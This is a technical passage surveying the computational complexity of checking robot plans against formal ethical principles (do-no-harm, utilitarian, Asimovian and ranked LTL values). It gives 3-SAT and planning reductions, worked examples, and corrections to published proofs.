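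The "morality level" is the position of the desires in the list. At level 3 they come last, after both values, and the robot asks because the plans first differ on annoyance. At level 2 they come between danger and annoyance, so the robot sounds the horn. Next to the operating theatre, the horn would violate the top value, so the robot asks even at level 2. At level 1 it would sound the horn there too, so Grandi and colleagues recommend allowing only levels 2 and 3 for this robot.

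They suggest level 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation. The name "morality level" fits this case badly, because the patient's need for blood is a moral reason for the urgency. A modeller could get the same behaviour by making timely delivery a value and ranking it above politeness. Another limitation is that a rule is either satisfied or violated, so ten blasts of the horn count the same as one.

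*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* gives an example in which a robot's plan depends on how its values are ranked. A childcare robot has one toy and two children. It gives the toy to one of them if the top values are that each child has a toy, but keeps it if the top value is that the children have equally many toys. Checking either plan against either ranking is easy, but doing so doesn't help anyone choose the ranking.

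### Why comparing two plans is in P

Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans by ranked values is in P. The procedure simulates both plans, evaluates every formula once on each trace, and compares the results from the highest rank down. Their proof evaluates formulas by recursion, which is slow if taken literally, because each "until" evaluates its parts again at every later state, and the repetitions multiply when "untils" are nested. Storing the truth value of each part at each state in a table avoids this repetition.

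The comparison also gives a short explanation of the choice, because a single rank always determines which plan is better. For example, the robot asked instead of sounding the horn because the horn would have annoyed someone. But the comparison covers only those two plans, and determining whether any better plan exists is much harder.

### Other rule languages

Businesses have long written rules of this kind for their own procedures. DECLARE, the standard language for describing business processes by rules, consists of templates that translate into LTLf. Filled in with moral or legal content, three of them look like this:

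| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Report every error, at once or later | G(error → F report) |
| Give no treatment before consent | (¬treat U consent) ∨ G ¬treat |
| Never both submit and approve the payment | F submit → ¬F approve |

The table method checks each of these on a recorded or simulated run with little computation. Checking a whole process with branches takes more computation because the process allows many different runs. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen showed in 2015 that no polynomial-time algorithm can check such a process against conditional obligations with deadlines unless P = NP.

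Real rules also have exceptions, as when visitors must stay out of a ward unless they are close family. Defeasible logic handles these by letting one rule override another. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that every conclusion in its basic propositional version can be derived in time proportional to the size of the rule set. A checker could therefore work out at each step of a trace which duties are in force and still finish in polynomial time. By contrast, deciding whether one statement follows from others in standard deontic logic, a general logic of "ought" and "may", is PSPACE-complete.

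Rules that are quick to check may still be impossible to satisfy together. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, deciding whether any trace satisfies a given LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete. Someone who writes a long rule book may therefore be unable to tell whether an agent could ever obey it, even though any particular plan is easy to check against it.

### What a single trace leaves out

Suppose a robot opens a valve and the cellar floods. In one version of the model, the water comes in through the valve. In another, a storm floods the cellar at the same moment whatever the robot does. The plan produces the same trace in both versions, so every LTLf formula has the same value. Yet the do-no-harm principle forbids the plan in the first version, where the cellar would have stayed dry without it, and permits it in the second. So no formula about the trace can express in general that the agent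 caused the harm.

The same argument applies to harm as a means. If the trolley in the footbridge case would have stopped by itself, pushing the man leads to the same states, but his death no longer saves anyone. The argument also applies to the claim that no better action was available, because adding a better action to the task doesn't change the old plan's trace. De Giacomo and Vardi write that these logics concern "the runs that actually happen", not those that were possible.

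A constraint can be much harder to check when it also depends on what would have happened in other runs. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) call an agent passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. When two cars enter a junction together and collide, each is passively responsible, because each could have waited. The outcome is expressed as an LTLf formula, so checking that it occurred is easy, but deciding whether the agent is passively responsible for it is NP-complete.

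### Bookkeeping facts

Quick checks can also detect a passing harm if a fact in the model permanently records it. In the hospital model, once an action by the robot makes *delayed*, *annoyed* or *dangerous* true, that fact stays true, so the final state alone shows whether the robot ever annoyed anyone.

For rules about the past, a program can automatically add the facts needed to check them to the planning task. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) uses a logic with the operators Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"). In one example, a robot must finish a task t without having been in area a since the area was sanitized, which is written t ∧ (¬a S sanitized). A formula φ₁ S φ₂ is true now if φ₂ is true now, or if φ₁ is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago, so evaluating it requires only the current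 state and one stored bit. The paper's translation adds such bits to the planning task as extra facts, and the rule becomes an ordinary condition on the final state. The task grows only polynomially, and existing planners can handle it.

This logic can express exactly the same properties as LTLf, but the best known translations between the two can make a formula triply exponentially longer. It is therefore better to write rules about the past, such as one requiring prior consent, in this logic and rules about the future, such as one requiring that errors be reported, in LTLf.

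Automatic translation helps only with rules about facts that are already in the model. The modeller still has to decide which harms to represent and list each one as an effect of every action and event that can cause it. If a hospital robot's voice also distracts surgeons, but nobody has listed that as an effect of *ask*, the robot's plan can pass the check even though it distracts them.

Bookkeeping also allows a limited counterfactual check. One can duplicate every variable and let the copies change only through exogenous events, as if the agent did nothing. A single simulation then shows whether any harm present at the end is absent from the copy, which means inaction would have avoided it. Parker and colleagues use a duplicated model in a similar way, with a planner choosing the agent's actions. But one copy covers only one alternative, so it would miss the harm done by the robot that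 shuts the gate and reopens it. Covering every subplan of a plan with 30 actions would require more than a billion copies.

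## Why is it hard to check that a plan causes no avoidable harm?

The do-no-harm principle compares a plan with all its subplans. Any subset of the plan's actions is a subplan, so a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subplans, counting the plan itself. A fast checker would need to rule out most of them without examining each one. Lindner and colleagues proved that no method can check the principle quickly for every plan unless P = NP.

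### Why a few deletions are not enough

Testing one deletion at a time can miss avoidable harm, whether the checker deletes whole actions or single effects. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle in a dark bedroom where someone is trying to sleep, and the harmful fact is that the room is lit. A checker that deletes one action at a time would conclude that the light was unavoidable, because deleting either action still leaves the room lit by the other.

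Leaving out all the similar actions together doesn't work either. If the light is on at the start and the robot presses the toggle switch twice, the light ends up on, just as it would if the robot had left out both presses. The robot could have avoided the harm only by pressing the switch once.

A checker can miss an avoidable harm even if it tries deleting each command in turn and also compares the plan with doing nothing. For example, the gate beside the busy road is open at the start, and the robot sends three commands, *shut*, *open*, *open*. The command *open* has no effect on a gate that is already open. The gate ends up open if the robot leaves out any one command, and also if it sends none. Of the eight subplans, only *shut* alone leaves the gate shut, and the checker never tries it.

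### The proof

To show that a plan is impermissible, it is enough to name a harmful fact and a list of actions to leave out. We can check this witness by simulating the plan with and without those actions. The fact must hold at the end of the first simulation but not the second. Impermissibility is therefore in NP, and permissibility is in coNP. The witness also explains the rejection, for example "the gate would be shut if you had left out both *open* commands".

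To show that the problem is also coNP-hard, Lindner and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula has three literals, which are variables or their negations. For a formula with variables v₁, …, vₙ and m clauses, the planning task has one yes-or-no variable for each vᵢ, one variable cⱼ for each clause, and two more, g and b. All of them are false at the start. The goal is that g is true. The only harmful fact is that b is false, which has the value −1, and everything else has the value 0. The actions have no preconditions:

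| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Vᵢ, one for each variable | makes vᵢ true |
| Cⱼ, one for each clause | makes cⱼ true if at least one literal in clause j is true |
| G | makes g true, and makes b true if every cⱼ is true |
| B | makes b false |

The plan to be judged is V₁, …, Vₙ, C₁, …, Cₘ, G, B. It reaches the goal, and because B comes last, it ends with b false, which is the harm.

A subplan avoids the harm only if b is true at the end. Only G can make b true, and only when every cⱼ is true, so the subplan must keep G and every Cⱼ. It must also leave out B, which would undo G's effect. Only the actions Vᵢ are optional. If the subplan keeps Vᵢ, the variable vᵢ is true when the clauses are evaluated, and otherwise it is false. Each choice of Vᵢ actions is therefore one assignment of truth values, and b becomes true exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause.

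So the plan is impermissible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The plan has n + m + 2 actions, so the translation is fast, and a fast test for do-no-harm would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Together with the short witness, this reduction shows that the problem is coNP-complete.

In the proof printed in Lindner and colleagues' 2019 paper and its 2018 workshop version, G makes b false. This must be a misprint, because nothing would then make b true and every plan of this kind would be permissible. The last sentence of the proof also calls impermissibility "co-NP-hard" instead of NP-hard. A smaller problem is that the paper's planning language lets each effect appear only once in an action, while Cⱼ needs the same effect under three different conditions. Splitting Cⱼ into three actions, one for each literal, solves this without changing the argument.

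### A worked example

For the formula (v₁ or not v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃), the plan is V₁, V₂, V₃, C₁, C₂, G, B. If the agent carries out the whole plan, all three variables are true, which satisfies the first clause but not the second.

| Left out | c₁ | c₂ | b just before B's turn | b at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true | false | false | false |
| V₁, V₂ or V₃ | true | true | true | false |
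| C₁ | false | false | false | false |
| C₂ | true | false | false | false |
| G | true | false | false | false |
| B | true | false | false | false |
| V₁ and B | true | true | true | true |

None of the seven single deletions removes the harm. Leaving out one of the Vᵢ satisfies both clauses, but the harm remains because of B. Leaving out B alone doesn't help because the second clause is still false. Leaving out both V₁ and B removes the harm.

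Six of the formula's eight possible assignments satisfy it, so six of the plan's 128 subplans avoid the harm. If a formula has only one satisfying assignment, only one subplan of the corresponding plan avoids the harm, however long the plan is.

The construction uses no preconditions, no exogenous events and only one harmful fact, so the test would still be hard in a planning language limited in these ways.

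### Harm as a means, and double effect

Checking that a plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle is also coNP-complete. A witness that the plan violates the principle consists of a harmful fact in the final state, a goal fact, and a list of the actions from which to delete the harmful effect. One simulates the plan with and without those effects and checks that the goal fact holds only in the original run.

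Lindner and colleagues give only a sketch of the hardness proof, in which the harmful effects enable exogenous events that set the variables. Ordinary actions can set them instead. Suppose the only harmful fact is that h is true, and the goal is that g is true. At the start, g is true and all other variables are false.

1. For each variable vᵢ, the plan has an action Hᵢ that makes h true. Right after it comes an action Rᵢ that makes vᵢ true if h is true, and resets h to false.
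2. One more such pair, H₀ and R₀, does the same for an extra variable v₀ that appears in no clause.
3. The actions Cⱼ evaluate the clauses as before.
4. An action G makes g false if every cⱼ is true and v₀ is false.
5. A last action makes h true, so that the harm is present in the final state.

The unmodified plan makes v₀ true, so G does nothing and the goal holds. Deleting the harmful effect from Hᵢ leaves vᵢ false, so a choice of deletions is again an assignment of truth values. The goal fails exactly when the deletions include the effect from H₀ and the remaining choices satisfy the formula. The harm is therefore a means to the goal if and only if the formula is satisfiable. For the formula in the worked example, deleting the effect from H₀ and H₁ makes the goal fail.

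The result for double effect follows if the goal fact is given the value 2. No action in the plan is then bad, the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and the final state is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The plan therefore passes the other four conditions, and the verdict depends only on whether the harm is a means. The problem is also still in coNP, because the other four conditions can be checked in polynomial time.

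### What the baseline costs

The number of simulations a harm test needs depends on what we compare the plan with. Comparing it with doing nothing takes one simulation in addition to the plan's own. For a plan with n actions, deleting each action in turn takes n additional simulations, and trying every way to delete up to k actions takes roughly nᵏ, which is polynomial in n if k is fixed. The counts in the table include the simulation of the plan itself.

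| Plan compared with | Simulations, n actions | n = 22 | A harm the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2 | 2 | shutting the gate and reopening it |
| Each single deletion | n + 1 | 23 | lighting a lamp and a candle |
| All deletions of at most two actions | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 254 | lighting a lamp and two candles |
| Every subplan | 2ⁿ | 4,194,304 | none |

For a plan of 1,000 actions, testing every way to delete up to two actions takes 500,501 simulations, and testing every way to delete up to three takes about 167 million. Testing every subplan would take a 302-digit number of simulations.

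The three computationally easier tests are complete but not sound: they never reject a plan that do-no-harm permits, because they look only at some of its subplans, but they pass some plans that it forbids. Comparing a plan with doing nothing would permit a robot to pull a drowning man out of a river and throw him back in, since he would have drowned anyway. Testing single deletions catches this, because the man survives if the robot leaves out the throw. But a test with at most k deletions permits any harm that k + 1 of the agent's actions would each cause on their own, because at least one of those actions always remains. This is worrying if a planner searches for plans that pass the test, because it may only need to add one more action that causes the same harm.

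The quick tests work better together. If a plan ends with a harm that doing nothing would have avoided, it fails do-no-harm, because doing nothing is one of its subplans. One extra simulation finds all such cases, including the lamp and candle example with any number of lamps and candles. The checker has to search the other subplans only if the harm would have been there anyway. It then has to find out whether part of the plan would have prevented the harm if the rest had not brought it back. Every plan in the 3-SAT proof requires this search, since b is false at the start and stays false if the agent does nothing.

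The plan *shut*, *open*, *open* causes avoidable harm that can't be detected by comparing it with doing nothing or with deleting a single action. Testing the subplans that keep at most k actions would catch this plan, because *shut* alone keeps the gate shut. This takes about as much computation as testing deletions of at most k actions. But if shutting the gate takes more than k steps and the robot reopens it more than k times, the plan passes all of these tests.

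The full test may not always give the better verdict. Suppose a patient has a fever and a dangerous infection. Drug A cures the fever, and drug B cures the infection but causes a fever. A robot that gives only B passes do-no-harm, because the patient would have had a fever anyway. A robot that gives A and then B fails, because the patient would have no fever if the robot had stopped after A. Yet both plans leave the patient in the same condition, which is better than going untreated. Lindner and colleagues justify the stricter baseline by arguing that the second action does harm in the state in which the agent performs it. This argument is convincing for the drowning man but much less so for the fever, so a modeller may not want some of the verdicts that make the full test hard to compute.

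When a task has few states, checking a plan also takes less work than the number of subplans suggests. One of Benninger's algorithms stores the states that the subplans reach instead of the subplans themselves, so subplans that lead to the same state count only once. For a plan of a thousand presses of one toggle switch, it never stores more than two states.

### Redundant steps in plans

Planning researchers had run into the same combinations of deletions decades earlier, when they asked which steps of a plan are unnecessary. In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, Fink and Yang call a plan well-justified if leaving out any single action would stop it from reaching its goal, and perfectly justified if leaving out any group of actions would. One of their examples is a plan to heat water by filling a cup, emptying it, filling it again, and putting it in the microwave. Dropping only the emptying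 makes the second filling impossible, because the cup is already full, and dropping only the second filling leaves the cup empty. Dropping both steps together still leaves a working plan, so the original is well-justified but not perfectly justified.

According to *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?* (Bachor, Dekker and Behnke, 2025), checking whether a plan is well-justified is in P, and checking whether it is perfectly justified is coNP-complete. The harm test is similar, since it is easy for single deletions and hard for arbitrary ones. Bachor, Dekker and Behnke also point out that Fink and Yang called checking perfect justification NP-complete, although Fink and Yang's proof shows that it is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer can be proved by giving a shorter plan, made by deleting actions from the original, that still works.

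A second proof that the harm test is coNP-hard turns the older question, whether a plan is perfectly justified, into a question about harm. The proof gives every action in the plan an extra effect that records that it ran. The only harmful fact is that b is false, as it is at the start. For each action, the proof also adds a step at the end of the plan that makes b true if the goal holds and that action did not run. In the full plan every action runs, so b stays false. The agent could have avoided this harm exactly if some smaller set of its actions would have reached the goal. The original plan is therefore perfectly justified if and only if the extended plan satisfies do-no-harm.

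Fink and Yang also described a greedy method, which Nakhost and Müller later rediscovered in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (2010). It leaves out one action, skips each later action whose preconditions no longer hold, and checks whether the remaining actions still reach the goal. If they do, it removes all the actions it left out. This takes time proportional to n² × p, where p is the largest number of preconditions of any action. In the water example, leaving out the emptying makes the second filling inapplicable, so the method removes both steps together.

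The single-deletion test for harm can remove more than one action, because subplans skip any action that has become inapplicable. Deleting "unlock the door" also removes everything the robot would have done behind the door. The test misses groups of actions that don't depend on each other, such as lighting the lamp and lighting the candle.

The greedy method can also settle for a worse plan than necessary, as an example from Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, illustrates. Three facts are false at the start, and the goal is to make them all true. Each action in the plan requires the facts it changes to have the opposite value beforehand:

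| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| a₁ | makes v₁ and v₂ true |
| a₂ | makes v₁ and v₂ false |
| a₃ | makes v₁ true |
| a₄ | makes v₃ true |
| a₅ | makes v₂ true |

The first two actions, a₁ and a₂, form a loop back to the starting state. Cutting the loop leaves a₃, a₄ and a₅, none of which is redundant. The greedy method gets the same result because it tries removing a₁ first, which makes a₂ inapplicable. But removing a₂ alone would have made a₃ and a₅ inapplicable, leaving only a₁ and a₄. Being sure of finding the lowest-cost version requires considering combinations of actions to remove, although Salerno and colleagues managed this for 688 of 700 benchmark plans.

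Later work has looked at which restrictions make the problem easier. *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of planning questions, asks only whether a single action or two consecutive actions can be removed from a plan, because a program can check those cases in polynomial time. Requiring the actions to be consecutive limits the number of pairs to n − 1 for a plan with n actions. The same test would be weak for harm, because it could miss a pair of actions separated by another, as when a robot lights the lamp, does something else, and then lights the candle.

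Checking even one deletion can be hard if the order of the steps is flexible. In *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, Olz and Bercher (2019) studied plans that leave the order of some steps open. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether one can remove a given step if one may then add constraints on the order of the others. This problem doesn't arise in Lindner and colleagues' test, because their plans have a fixed order, but it could arise for agents that run several steps in parallel if the test allowed the remaining steps to be rearranged.

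A budget makes choosing a subplan hard for a different reason. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, consider an operator who must cut the cost of an approved plan and can do so only by removing steps, as can happen in space missions with strict safety standards. Deciding whether any subplan within the budget has at least a given value is NP-complete. Their proof uses actions that don't affect each other and whose values equal their costs, so the question becomes whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target, a standard NP-complete problem.

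Do-no-harm is easy to check when no step in a plan affects any other, because each harm then depends on at most one action, and deleting actions one at a time reveals any avoidable harm. Some people would prefer a more lenient principle, under which a harm counts against an agent only if the agent could have avoided it without giving up too much good. Checking a plan would then mean deciding whether the agent could have avoided a given amount of harm without giving up more than a given amount of good. Del Toro and colleagues' argument applies to this problem too, so it is NP-hard even when no step affects any other.

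Redundant steps can hide a harm from the single-deletion test, and removing them before running this quick test only sometimes helps. It helps in the fever case if the goal is only to cure the infection, because drug A is then redundant and the plan passes without it. But two steps that the goal requires can each cause the same harm. A robot may need the lamp to find a bottle of medicine and the candle to warm it. Each lights the bedroom, so deleting either step leaves the harm in place and the test misses it.

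## Why is it harder still to check that no better plan exists?

Checking the do-no-harm principle requires comparing a plan only with shortened versions of itself, while checking the utilitarian and Asimovian principles requires comparing it with everything the agent could have done. These alternatives can include actions that aren't in the plan and can repeat any action any number of times. A plan of ten actions has 1,024 subplans but infinitely many alternatives, although these lead to a finite number of final states.

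Some of the alternatives are also far longer than the plan. Suppose the medicine a patient needs is in a safe whose lock is the binary counter with 30 switches. A robot can open the safe only once all the switches are on, so opening it takes 2³⁰ actions, or about 34 years at one action per second.

If an open safe is worth 1 and everything else 0, a robot that does nothing fails the utilitarian test because it could have reached a better outcome. It also fails the Asimovian test if the closed safe counts as a harmful fact. The natural witness, or proof that the robot fails, is the better plan, which contains more than a billion actions. Under do-no-harm, a witness is never much longer than the plan being checked.

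### Planning inside the test

Applying either principle requires knowing which outcomes the agent could reach, which planning programs try to determine. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that plan existence is PSPACE-complete even in STRIPS, a planning language whose variables are all either true or false. Bäckström and Nebel obtained the same result for SAS+. According to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, finding a shortest plan, or one whose actions have the lowest total weight, is also PSPACE-complete in both languages.

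Planning can be hard even when every action is simple. Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. If every action has only one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) investigates the hypothesis that solvable tasks of this kind always have small solutions, partly by running a satisfiability solver on small instances. If the hypothesis is true, a better plan for such a task is always short enough to serve as a witness, and the utilitarian test for these tasks is in coNP.

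### The utilitarian proof

Lindner and colleagues show that the utilitarian test is in PSPACE by describing a search for evidence against the plan. The search computes the value of the plan's final state, guesses a state with a higher value, and looks for a way to reach it. As in ordinary planning, this last step takes only polynomial memory. They compare the problem to over-subscription planning, in which an agent has more goals than it can achieve and looks for the most valuable combination.

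To show that the test is also PSPACE-hard, they translate plan existence into it. Let Π be any planning task with goal s⋆. The new task contains everything in Π and two more yes-or-no variables, g₁ and g₂, both false at the start. It also has two new actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | none | makes g₁ true |
| a₂ | s⋆, the goal of Π | makes g₂ true |

The new goal is that g₁ is true. Having g₁ true is worth 1, as is having g₂ true, and everything else is worth 0. The plan to be judged is a₁ alone, and its final state is worth 1.

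The agent can do better only by making g₂ true as well, for a total of 2. This requires a₂, which the agent can take only after reaching s⋆. The plan a₁ is therefore impermissible exactly when Π has a plan. If we had a fast test for utilitarian permissibility, we could use it to solve every planning problem quickly, and therefore every problem in PSPACE.

Lindner and colleagues call a₁ the only possible plan for the new task. This isn't literally true, since the agent could take other actions before or after a₁, but the proof doesn't depend on the claim. The variable g₁ is included only so that the judged sequence reaches a goal and counts as a plan.

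The test is hard because the verifier has to find out what is possible, and it would be just as hard if everyone agreed on every value. The construction contains no harm, no bad action and no trade-off between people's interests, so the difficulty doesn't come from weighing good against bad.

### The Asimovian proof

For the Asimovian principle, the verifier first simulates the plan and lists the harmful facts in its final state, at most one for each variable. For each fact, it runs a planner to see whether any sequence of actions ends without that fact. If the planner finds such a sequence for any of them, the plan is impermissible. Each search needs only polynomial memory, so the whole test does too.

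The hardness proof starts from a planning task with a single goal fact that is false at the start. It turns this into a new task where the only harmful fact is that the goal fact is false, which is worth −1. The plan to be judged is the empty plan, which leaves this harm in place. Another plan would avoid the harm exactly when it reaches the goal, so the empty plan is impermissible if and only if the original task has a plan.

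The printed proof at first has "permissible" where it should have "impermissible", but its last sentence is correct. It also includes tasks whose goal already holds at the start, which have to be excluded because the empty plan solves them and is permissible. Neither point affects the theorem. Deciding "yes" takes the same amount of memory as deciding "no", since a program can reverse its answer at the end.

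If the utilitarian test were in coNP, like the do-no-harm test, then NP, coNP and PSPACE would all be the same class, which few theorists expect.

### When an agent's values conflict

Grandi and colleagues found the same difficulty in their system of ranked values. They define a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan of any length satisfies all of an agent's values. Detecting one is PSPACE-complete, because any planning task becomes a question about conflict if the agent's only value is that the goal eventually holds. (Their proof leaves out "eventually", without which the value would concern only the starting state.)

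An agent in a moral conflict must give up at least one value. A contraction is a set of the agent's values that a single plan can satisfy, and it is minimal if the agent cannot add back any value it gave up. An agent that must either kill a human or leave a door open has two minimal contractions, one for each value it could keep. Grandi and colleagues rank values because minimality alone does not distinguish between these two options.

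Checking that a contraction is minimal is also PSPACE-complete. The check needs few searches, but each one is hard. The verifier checks that some plan satisfies the remaining values, then adds back each abandoned value in turn and checks that no plan satisfies the enlarged set. It never needs to add back two values at once, because a plan that satisfied both would also satisfy each separately. Testing single changes is therefore enough here, whereas it can miss avoidable harm under do-no-harm.

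Their third problem, non-dominance, is closest to the utilitarian test. It asks whether, given a plan and a number k, some plan of k steps is better according to the ranked values. Comparing two given plans is in P, but Grandi and colleagues prove that non-dominance is PSPACE-complete. This result depends on how k is written.

### How long may the better plan be?

The number 2³⁰ takes 31 digits to write in binary but more than a billion strokes in unary, which uses one stroke per unit. The choice of notation changes the length of the input, so it can move a problem from one complexity class to another.

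If k is written in unary, a better plan is at most as long as the input, so it is a short witness that can be checked by simulating both plans and comparing them. Deciding whether a better plan exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether none exists is in coNP.

Grandi and colleagues do not specify whether the bound k on plan length is written in unary or binary, and the two halves of their proof require different choices. The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a task has a plan with at most k actions, which is PSPACE-hard only if k can be exponentially large, as binary notation allows. The proof of membership in PSPACE goes through all possible plans while storing two at a time, which fails for binary k. A bound of 2³⁰ takes only 31 binary digits to write, and a plan of that length doesn't fit into memory polynomial in the number of digits. One can repair this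 half by generating the rival plan step by step and storing only the current state, the step count, and what each value still requires. The theorem is then correct for binary k, but for unary k it would be false unless NP = PSPACE.

The problem is still hard when the horizon is short, as a small change to the 3-SAT construction for do-no-harm shows. The agent again has an action Vᵢ for each variable, which makes it true, and an action Cⱼ for each clause, which evaluates it. The agent can now choose the order of its actions, so it could change a variable between evaluating one clause and the next. To prevent this, an action L locks the variables, and the agent can take the Vᵢ only before L and the Cⱼ only after it. The agent can take a last action only if every clause is true, and that action produces something worth 1.

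For n variables and m clauses, let k be n + m + 2. The agent can reach the value 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so doing nothing is permissible exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The utilitarian test with a short horizon is therefore coNP-complete, like the do-no-harm test.

Lindner and colleagues set no limit on the length of the alternatives, so under their principle the robot acts wrongly by not spending 34 years on the safe. Most people would call that unreasonable. A limit on length, or horizon, solves the problem, but it shouldn't depend on the plan that the agent proposes. Suppose a robot can carry one person out of a burning house in ten actions and two people in twenty. If the verifier considers only alternatives that are no longer than the proposal, the robot can pass by proposing to rescue one person. The horizon should depend on the situation, for example on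 the time until the roof collapses.

A horizon excludes plans that take too long to carry out, but not plans that are too hard to find. If the safe opened when a robot set 300 switches to satisfy a complicated formula, the better plan might take only a few minutes to carry out. Even if no computer could find the right switch settings in a century, the robot would still fail the utilitarian test for not carrying out that plan.

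### Listing every state

The PSPACE results also depend on the compact description of the world. If the input instead lists every possible state and the state each action leads to, a program can start at s₀, follow every action from every state it reaches, and mark each state the first time it gets there. If events happen at set times, each entry also has to include the time. The program processes each entry once, so it runs in polynomial time relative to the length of the list. The marked states that remain possible after the last event are enough to settle both the utilitarian and the Asimovian test.

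The difficulty is the length of the list, which doubles with each yes-or-no variable. Thirty variables give about a billion states, which a computer can still handle. With 20 actions per state and ten million steps per second, the search takes about 36 minutes, and the marks take up 134 megabytes. With 60 variables, the same search takes about 73,000 years, and the marks take up 144 petabytes. A verifier can therefore use this method to get an exact answer for a small household task, but not for a much larger one.

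| Alternatives that count | Length of a better plan | Checking that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| at most k actions, k in unary | no longer than the input | coNP-complete |
| at most k actions, k in binary | can be exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| any number of actions | can be exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| any number, with every state listed | less than the number of states | polynomial time |

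### Can a moral theory be too hard to follow?

In an early analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) compared the computational complexity of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology. It defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory and analysed how long each condition takes to check. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two were equally complex.

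*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports Reynolds's finding that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case. It describes this as conflicting with the results of Lindner and colleagues, whose deontological test takes linear time. The results for consequentialism don't conflict, because any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time. For deontology, the difference depends on what one takes the theory to require, so each result holds only for one formal version of it. Looking up one number per action is easy, but working out whether everyone could follow the same rule, as Kant asks, may be very hard.

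Stenseke's longer study, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, separates the difficulty of choosing from the difficulty of predicting by giving the agent an oracle that immediately returns the value of any outcome. The agent must ask n questions to find the best of n single actions, and n(n + 1)/2 to find the best combination of at most two. For a combination of any size, it must ask 2ⁿ − 1, as with the salads, and more if the order matters. Ten actions form 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered sequences, even if the agent can use each action only once.

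This exponential result holds whether or not P equals NP, because the oracle's values need not follow any pattern, so an agent that skips even one combination might miss the best. The PSPACE theorem instead concerns planning tasks, where the values come from a short description. A program may be able to use that description to rule out many sequences at once. For example, if no action affects any other and the values add up, it can judge each action separately. The theorem implies that no such shortcut works quickly for every task unless P = PSPACE.

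Stenseke concludes from these and many other results that perfect moral machines are impossible, and proposes a "moral tractability thesis". It holds that moral behaviour and moral thinking are subject to the limits of feasible computation. In psychology, the thesis rules out explanations of human moral judgement that would require people to solve intractable problems. In ethics, it implies that a theory meant to guide action should only require people to solve problems they can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. Stenseke suggests revising theories that fail this test.

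The impossibility claim is convincing for a machine that must find the best plan in every possible situation, but it does not rule out one that finds the best plan in every situation it actually meets. The ethical half of the thesis is plausible as a requirement on advice, since telling people to do something they cannot work out is of little use. But a theory that is useless as advice can still be right about which plan is best.

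### A standard of rightness

Many consequentialists would reply that they meant utility as a standard of rightness, not as a method for making decisions. By this standard, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have had better results, whether or not anyone calculated this. *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a book-length defence of act utilitarianism, calls this standard a "criterion of rightness". A paramedic who follows a triage protocol may do the best thing possible without comparing any outcomes. If the patient would die during the calculation, calculating would be wrong by the utilitarian standard. Stenseke accepts that an agent may do better by the standard of one theory if it follows the rules of another.

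This reply defends the theory well and gives the agent a good excuse, but it leaves the difficulty with the verifier, who has to decide whether a plan meets the standard. The agent can follow a rule of thumb and happen to choose the best plan. To certify that it did, the verifier must show that no better plan exists.

A verifier could also use a decision procedure of its own. A hospital might approve any delivery plan that follows a list of rules, because checking more thoroughly would delay the blood and lead to deaths. A utilitarian can endorse that policy, but an approval then shows only that it was sensible to let the robot go ahead, not that no better plan existed.

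Stenseke suggests that when something has gone wrong, tractability can also help to distinguish immoral behaviour from a lack of time, memory or knowledge. The robot that doesn't find the setting for the 300 switches does the wrong thing by the utilitarian standard, but it would be odd to blame either the robot or a verifier that approved its plan.

### Settling for good enough

Another response is to give up on the best plan and accept one that is good enough, which economists and philosophers call satisficing. Stenseke and Balkenius compared this strategy with two others in a simulation with ten situations. Each action had a random value between −40 and +40, which the agents did not know at first. The first algorithm tried every action in a situation, then searched all the results each time the situation came up again. The satisficing algorithm repeated any action that had turned out to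 have a positive value. It was much faster but got worse outcomes. The third tried every action once and stored the best one as a rule. It did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

The stored rules worked because the same ten situations kept recurring and the agents could safely try even the worst actions. But a verifier usually has to judge plans for new situations before anyone carries them out.

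Satisficing makes a verifier's job easy only if the threshold doesn't depend on the best possible outcome. It is PSPACE-hard to check that a plan achieves at least 90% of the best possible value, and lowering the percentage doesn't help. In the utilitarian proof, the plan a₁ is worth 1, and the best outcome is worth 2 if the original task has a plan. Suppose g₂ is worth 100 instead of 1. The best outcome is then worth 101 if the original task has a plan and 1 if it doesn't, so checking whether a₁ achieves even 1% of the best value would decide whether the original task has a plan. The same argument shows that it is hard to check whether a plan is within a fixed amount of the best.

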